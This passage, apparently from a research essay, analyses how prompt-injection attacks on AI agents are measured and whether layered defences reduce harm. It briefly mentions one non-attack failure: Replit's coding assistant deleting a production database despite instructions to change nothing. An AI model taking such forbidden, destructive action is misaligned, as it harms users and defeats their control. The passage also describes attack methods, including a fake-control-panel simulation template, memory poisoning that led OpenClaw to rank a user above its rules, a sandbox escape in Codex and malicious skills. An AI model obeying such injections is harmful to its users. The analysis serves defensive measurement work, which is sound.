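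Several generations of models have appeared since, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now. The organisers promised quarterly updates, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* posts up to August 2026 list no results from another round. Contests seem to have continued, because OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attacks from them. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that beat their own models, so developers can train on those attacks before anyone reruns them.

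In an earlier contest, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* put the rate at one violation per 25 conversations, or 4%. The Arena's 3.2% is barely lower, and it came from different models, scenarios and rules, so comparing the two contests can't show whether agents had become more secure.

### Attacks that work on other models

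After the contest, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

A collection of attacks on weak models can make a strong model look almost immune. The Arena's collection has this bias, with 344 attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that beat Opus 4.5. On the full set, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded against it up to 5% of the time, and those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time. Opus 4.5 would presumably have done much worse on a set made up of attacks that had beaten other strong models.

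Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes, so an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again for each product. Participants submitted 63 nearly identical versions of a template that described the agent as being inside a simulation and included a fake control panel for it. Together, these versions succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

### What repetition does to a small rate

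A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until someone tries many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and 92% in 500. Comparison with published results shows that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder and the others are from Schneier.

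| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts | Success if independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Every reported rate is lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing per attempt in ten scenarios and never fails in another 90. Its average rate is 0.5%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, attackers will almost certainly have broken the ten weak ones and none of the rest, so the share broken is about 10%, far below 39%. In general, if *p* varies between scenarios,

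$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr] \;\le\; 1-\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)^k$$

where 𝔼 is the average over scenarios. The extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that won't break, or on those that have already broken.

Learning has the opposite effect. Someone who sees why an attack failed can write a better one, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. In the Arena, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for most models, which suggests that learning did not raise the overall success rate. But two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, began to fail much more often once participants found attack templates that worked widely.

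Reuse matters more than either effect once an attacker has found something that works. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to find an email that hijacks an assistant half the time, then sends it to 10,000 of the assistant's users. If their situations resemble the test and nobody blocks the email, about 5,000 will be affected, compared with the 50 predicted by applying the 0.5% rate (one success in 200 attempts) to 10,000 users.

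### Which measure supports which claim

Published tests use four main measures. The table gives a value of each for Opus 4.5, from the Arena except where noted.

| Measure | Value for Claude Opus 4.5 | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per attempt | 0.5% | The model resists this pool of attacks better than another model does |
| Rate after *k* attempts | 63% after 100, on the older Gray Swan benchmark | The model holds out, or doesn't, against an attacker who gives up after *k* tries |
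| Share of scenarios ever broken | 35% (13 of 37) | Attackers with this much effort can find a way in |
| Attacker cost | About 200 attempts per success | An attack would cost more than it is worth |

The success rate per attempt also predicts the total number of successful attacks, provided that future attacks resemble those in the test. At 0.5%, the expected number of successes in 500 attempts is 2.5, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the rate depends on who is attacking. Adding a thousand careless attempts by beginners to the test would lower the rate without making the model any safer.

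The share of scenarios ever broken avoids that problem, because failed attempts can't reduce it. The total is 37 because the organisers excluded four trial scenarios. More attempts can still raise the share, so the 24 scenarios in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded may be secure or may break with more attempts. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, but they made 63% more attempts against it.

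The effort an attack takes comes closest to what a defender wants to know, and it is the hardest thing to measure. Counting attempts is a poor way to measure it because their quality varies. When Ma and colleagues gave five automated attacks the same number of trials on an undefended GPT-4o-mini, their own program succeeded 52.4% of the time and the next best 23.1%. An attacker in a contest also loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff, and the attacker may never learn why it failed.

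Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average failure rates in OpenAI's indirect tests as 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, so Luna did best. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the rates after 15 attempts were 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%, so Luna did worst. The tests used different attacks and measures, and we can't tell from the published rates which of these caused the reversal.

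### What a standard test needs

A credible standard would have to include both automated and human attackers who adapt to the agent being tested. Testers can easily repeat automated attacks on every new model, but people still find weaknesses that automated searches miss, as they did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

The testers would have to state the attackers' budget in attempts, time and money, and what the attackers could see. They should report the attackers' success rate at several budgets, because a single figure doesn't show how fast the rate rises with the budget. They would also have to describe the whole system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a benchmark result holds only for the published combination of task, model, harness, budget and scoring method. A result for a model with its filters off is weak evidence about a product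 with them on, or about the same model in another company's harness.

Usefulness scores should come from the same configuration as the attack results, so that a developer can't report security with a strict setting and usefulness with a loose one. The tasks used to measure usefulness need to include vague requests and requests that require the agent to act on something a stranger wrote. Otherwise an agent could score well by ignoring all outside text.

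Long tasks are the largest gap in existing tests. AgentDojo starts fresh for each task, and the Arena gave each injection a single chance to work. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack that such tests miss, in which the injection tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. One defence they tested, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but they expect it might fail against an attack that waits. A better test would simulate weeks of work for the same user, let attackers plant text on one day, and count any harm that followed, including harm through the agent's memory.

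Some test cases have to stay hidden from developers, who could otherwise train on them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic kept its 129 browser environments out of training, but an outside body would be better placed to guarantee that. Hidden cases should also vary the attacker's strategy as well as the setting, because new scenarios aren't enough if the attacks in them are familiar. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a 2026 contest between attacking and defending agents in 21 hidden scenarios, run by the company and UC Berkeley. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks used the same few kinds of argument whatever the agent's job was. Testers could publish old cases as they replace them, so that others can check the scoring.

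A good score might still not predict how well an agent resists attackers who didn't take part in the test. Organisers could check by giving two separate teams the same budget and the same agents to attack. If both teams succeeded in a similar share of the scenarios and their results ranked the agents in the same order, buyers could treat the score as a property of the agent. If the results differed widely, the score would mostly reflect the skill of the team the developer had hired.

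## Whether layered defences reduce harm in use

Layered defence combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. If an agent has three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. But an attack that has fooled one layer may be better than average at fooling the next. If each later layer misses half of what passed the one before, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as much. Over 200 separate attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 18% in the first case and 99% in the second. Testing each layer by itself could give the same 10% in both cases, so it can't tell a buyer which of these systems they have.

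### When layers fail together

Layers fail together when one property of an attack defeats them all. Suppose 5% of attacks read like ordinary business email, and no layer that works by judging text can recognise them. Each layer also independently misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, so its overall miss rate is 10%. Three such layers together still miss 5% of attacks, nearly all of them the ones that read like ordinary email, and a fourth layer would hardly help. An attacker who works out what gets through will send only that, and every attack will succeed.

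The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, but the safeguards behind it worked on other principles, so the researchers had to find a separate flaw in each. Layers that work differently therefore make an attack take more work to develop, even when they don't stop it.

Some laboratory tests have attacked a model and its guard together. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best of the four filters added to GPT-5 Mini cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about a third, and two of the others didn't lower it at all. Anthropic's safeguards cut successful single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding by about 70%, but they cut successes against Opus 4.6 in screen control by only about 27% when the attacker had 200 attempts. These figures show that a guard can add much more protection in one setting than in another, but they don't directly measure whether the layers' failures are correlated,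 since enough attempts would get through independent layers too.

One layer can also weaken another. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment where the agent ran commands, so that a harmless command such as `git branch` ran the attacker's code. Cursor's list of approved commands made the attack easier, because the agent ran anything on the list without asking. In OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the agent's output could redefine the boundary of its sandbox. An attacker who hijacked the model could therefore also escape the sandbox, which was meant to contain a hijacked model.

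Tests that reset the agent before each attack can miss defences that fail gradually. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a test in which the open-source agent OpenClaw refused to run a malicious command. A user with no special privileges then sent it a series of ordinary Discord messages, which filled its long-term memory with notes that it trusted. Eventually the agent ranked that user's requests above its own rules and ran the command.

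### From attack success to harm

An attack success rate doesn't show how often anyone attacks or what a success costs the victim. Expected harm depends on all three:

$$H = N \times s \times L$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed and *L* is the average loss per success. Suppose a company's email assistants face 10,000 injection attempts a year. The company improves its defences, and because the assistants now seem safer, it lets them pay invoices as well as read them.

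| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old defences | 10,000 | 1% | £500 | £50,000 |
| New defences, same access | 10,000 | 0.1% | £500 | £5,000 |
| New defences, wider access | 10,000 | 0.1% | £5,000 | £50,000 |

Successful attacks fell tenfold, but the assistants' wider access offset that gain, leaving the expected loss unchanged. The company may be better off because its assistants do more work, but it can't claim that the new defences have reduced harm.

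The number of attempts can also change, because attackers respond to how much an attack earns. If the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, an attempt earns £5 on average in the first row of the table and 50p in the second. An attack that costs £1 per attempt would therefore stop being profitable in the second row, and harm from it could fall by much more than a factor of ten. In the third row an attempt earns £5 again, so the attacker returns. Google also expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, and argues that agents are becoming more valuable targets as they grow more capable, while automation makes attacks cheaper. Both changes would increase attempts.

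Averaging losses across all attacks can hide the most harmful ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful injections only change an assistant's tone, and one empties a bank account. A layer that stops only the 99 harmless injections cuts the success rate by 99% but leaves the harm almost unchanged. Researchers therefore have to calculate *N* × *s* × *L* separately for each kind of attack and add up the results. They also have to count the legitimate work that a layer blocks, which is a loss to the user even when there is no attack.

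### Injections on public web pages

Evidence about *N* is beginning to appear. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for known phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

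Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the user's files, but Google found little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

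Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the 32% rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also omits most social media, and the search could miss injections in unfamiliar wording. The scan counts attempts, but it doesn't measure how many agents visited the pages, how many followed the injected instructions or what anyone lost.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), another published scan, does include the counts. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

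Few of these resemble the attacks that worry security teams. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Site operators had put 81% of the archive's injections on their own sites, often apparently to interfere with bots that copy their content. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in visitors' comments, where an outsider could target the users of someone else's site. About 45% were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so a model given only the page's text would never receive them.

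Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Multiplying 8% by the number of injections would not estimate the number of victims, because the trials took place in a laboratory and most of the instructions are harmless. An estimate would also require data on how often agents read each page, since one injection on a popular shopping site could reach thousands of users in a day.

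Neither scan covers private email or shared documents, where EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have appeared. The results are consistent with few serious attacks on the open web, but they are weak evidence about attacks on an assistant that reads its user's inbox.

### Detections and incident records

Security companies can see some of the private traffic. Check Point Research reports that its detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. Long inputs are more typical of injections hidden in documents and web pages, so the company interprets the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat.

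The detection rate for long inputs approached 1% in May, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all prompts or only of long ones. Check Point Research's summary describes it as a share of observed prompts, while the chart in the full report has separate rates for long and short inputs, which suggests a share of the long ones. The company also says that prompts have grown longer as agents have become more common, so if the figure is a share of all prompts, it could have risen simply because more prompts were long.

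False alarms are another possible explanation. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 long prompts are attacks, and a detector catches them all but also flags 0.9% of the harmless prompts. It will flag about 1,000 prompts, or 1% of the total, and only a tenth of those will be attacks. A change in the detector or in the mix of customers could then produce a large rise in alerts without any increase in attacks. The count also omits attacks that succeeded without being detected.

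OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its list of the top ten risks to applications built on language models. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter.

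Experts ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as proof that defences are working.

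That conclusion doesn't follow from the records. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if victims never noticed, or if the person filing the report recorded the leaked data but not the email that caused the leak. The last possibility is serious because OWASP's separate report on agents links injection to six of its ten categories of risk. Researchers would have to know how many attacks the defences stopped before crediting them with the low count. As it stands, no count could disprove the defence explanation, because a low one is taken as evidence that teams are fighting injection and a high one would have been taken as evidence that injection is dangerous.

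The number of records also doesn't show how much harm occurred. EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would count as one record, and so could a theft from thousands of people. Advisory counts for individual products have a similar weakness. Help Net Security reports 57 security advisories for n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, and 22 for Claude Code. A project can have many advisories because it has many flaws, or because many people examine it and its developers publish what they find.

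Two of the cases that Check Point collects show how incomplete these records can be. Microsoft found 50 instances, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that planted a note in an assistant's memory telling it to trust the company. A user who then gets slanted recommendations has no reason to report anything. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers put 44 malicious skills into OpenClaw's store, and people downloaded them more than 12,500 times. Each download installed software that steals credentials, so the download total is closer to a count of successful attacks, but it doesn't show how many different people were affected or what the attackers did with the credentials.

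### Studies that could measure harm avoided

The harm a layer prevents is the difference between the loss that occurred and the loss that would have occurred without that layer. None of the sources above measures this, and neither do AgentDojo, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena or the developers' system cards. Companies that run agents for millions of users may be able to estimate it from their own records, but a public claim that layered defences reduce harm needs evidence that outsiders can check.

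Researchers could start by comparing the complete system with versions that each lack one layer, giving attackers the same budget against every version. The attackers have to adapt to each version separately. Attacks developed against the complete system already beat every layer, so reusing them on a version with one layer missing would make that layer look useless. Attacks developed against the model with no defences would make the same layer look more effective than it is.

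Testing three layers by removing one at a time requires four versions of the system, one with all the layers and three that each lack one. If two layers do the same job, both would seem unnecessary in this test, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing all eight combinations would reveal the overlap. The study should also run every layer on every attack, even after another layer has blocked it, to show directly how often the layers miss the same attacks. This study could show what each layer adds under attack, but it would still measure attack success and not harm.

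Companies could test whether a new layer of defence reduces harm by introducing it in stages. Researchers would randomly choose which offices or customers get it first, then compare losses in the same month between those that have the layer and those still waiting for it. Simply comparing losses before and after would be misleading, because models, attackers and the agents' access all change over time.

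Serious incidents may be too rare for a small study. Suppose one agent in 1,000 suffers a successful attack each month and the new layer halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 agent-months in each group, or nearly 4,000 agents for a year. They would expect about 47 successful attacks in the group without the layer and 24 in the group with it. Real attacks come in waves, so the study would probably have to be larger. Attackers who fail against protected companies may move to those still waiting for the layer, which would exaggerate its benefit.

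If the protected group lost less money and its agents had the same access as the other group's, the layer would have reduced harm. If the protected group had fewer successful attacks but similar losses, the layer was probably stopping attacks that did little damage. Researchers would also have to record any access that companies added during the study, because a company that trusts its new safeguard may give its agents more access, as the one in the table did.

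Companies could estimate the missing count of attempts by planting test injections. A company would send its own agents harmless injections, such as a request to open a web address that the company controls, and record which layer stopped each one. Suppose the layers catch 80% of the planted injections, and staff confirm 400 real attacks among the alerts. If real attacks are as easy to catch, attackers made about 500 attempts and about 100 got through. The estimate would be too low if real attackers were more skilful than the testers. Companies would also have to keep changing the planted text so that the layers didn't become tuned to it.

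Shared incident reports would show whether results from one company apply to others. Several laws already require some reports, but they cover different organisations and events. The deadlines that Help Net Security lists range from four hours under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, to 15 days under California's SB 53. Short deadlines help authorities respond, but a company rarely knows its losses after four hours. A useful system would also require a later report on what the attacker wrote, which layers were active, what access the agent had and what the incident cost.

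The study would also need to measure how much the agents were used, such as by the number of tasks they completed. Otherwise, a company with a million agents would look worse than a company with a hundred. Companies that monitor carefully would also report more incidents than those that don't, so each should publish how many planted test injections its monitoring caught. The reports should include failures that didn't involve an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Limits on what an agent can delete would reduce this kind of harm, but a study that counted only attacks would miss that benefit.

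### What the logs would reveal

All these studies need detailed logs. To find out why an attack succeeded, investigators have to know what text the agent read and where it came from, what each layer decided, which tools the agent called and what happened afterwards. For an email assistant, such a log amounts to a second copy of the inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to take part in a study, and it gives attackers another valuable target. The log also contains the attacker's text, so an investigator who asks an AI agent to read it may expose that agent to the same injection.

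Companies could keep the text private and share only incident counts. Even a count may reveal that a company has been attacked, but cryptographic methods let several companies calculate a total without disclosing their own figures. In a simple version, one company adds a secret random number to its count and another subtracts the same number, so the two cancel in the sum. The organisers can then add a small random error to the total, which makes it hard to infer whether any single incident is in the data. An error of around 14 would hide one incident but hardly affect a total of 2,000. The same error would make one company's count of five useless, so this approach suits industry totals better than comparisons between firms.

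Companies could also compare coded fingerprints of hostile text to see whether the same attack had reached several of them. This would work well for crude attacks, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their scan. But a fingerprint changes when the wording does, so this method would miss attackers who write a new message for each target.

For those attacks, somebody has to read the original text. A company could encrypt its full logs, release only the part related to a confirmed incident, and delete the rest after a fixed period. A short period protects users better but makes slow attacks harder to trace. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and an injection stored in an agent's memory causes a theft after 60, investigators can measure the loss but can't tell which layer let the injection in.
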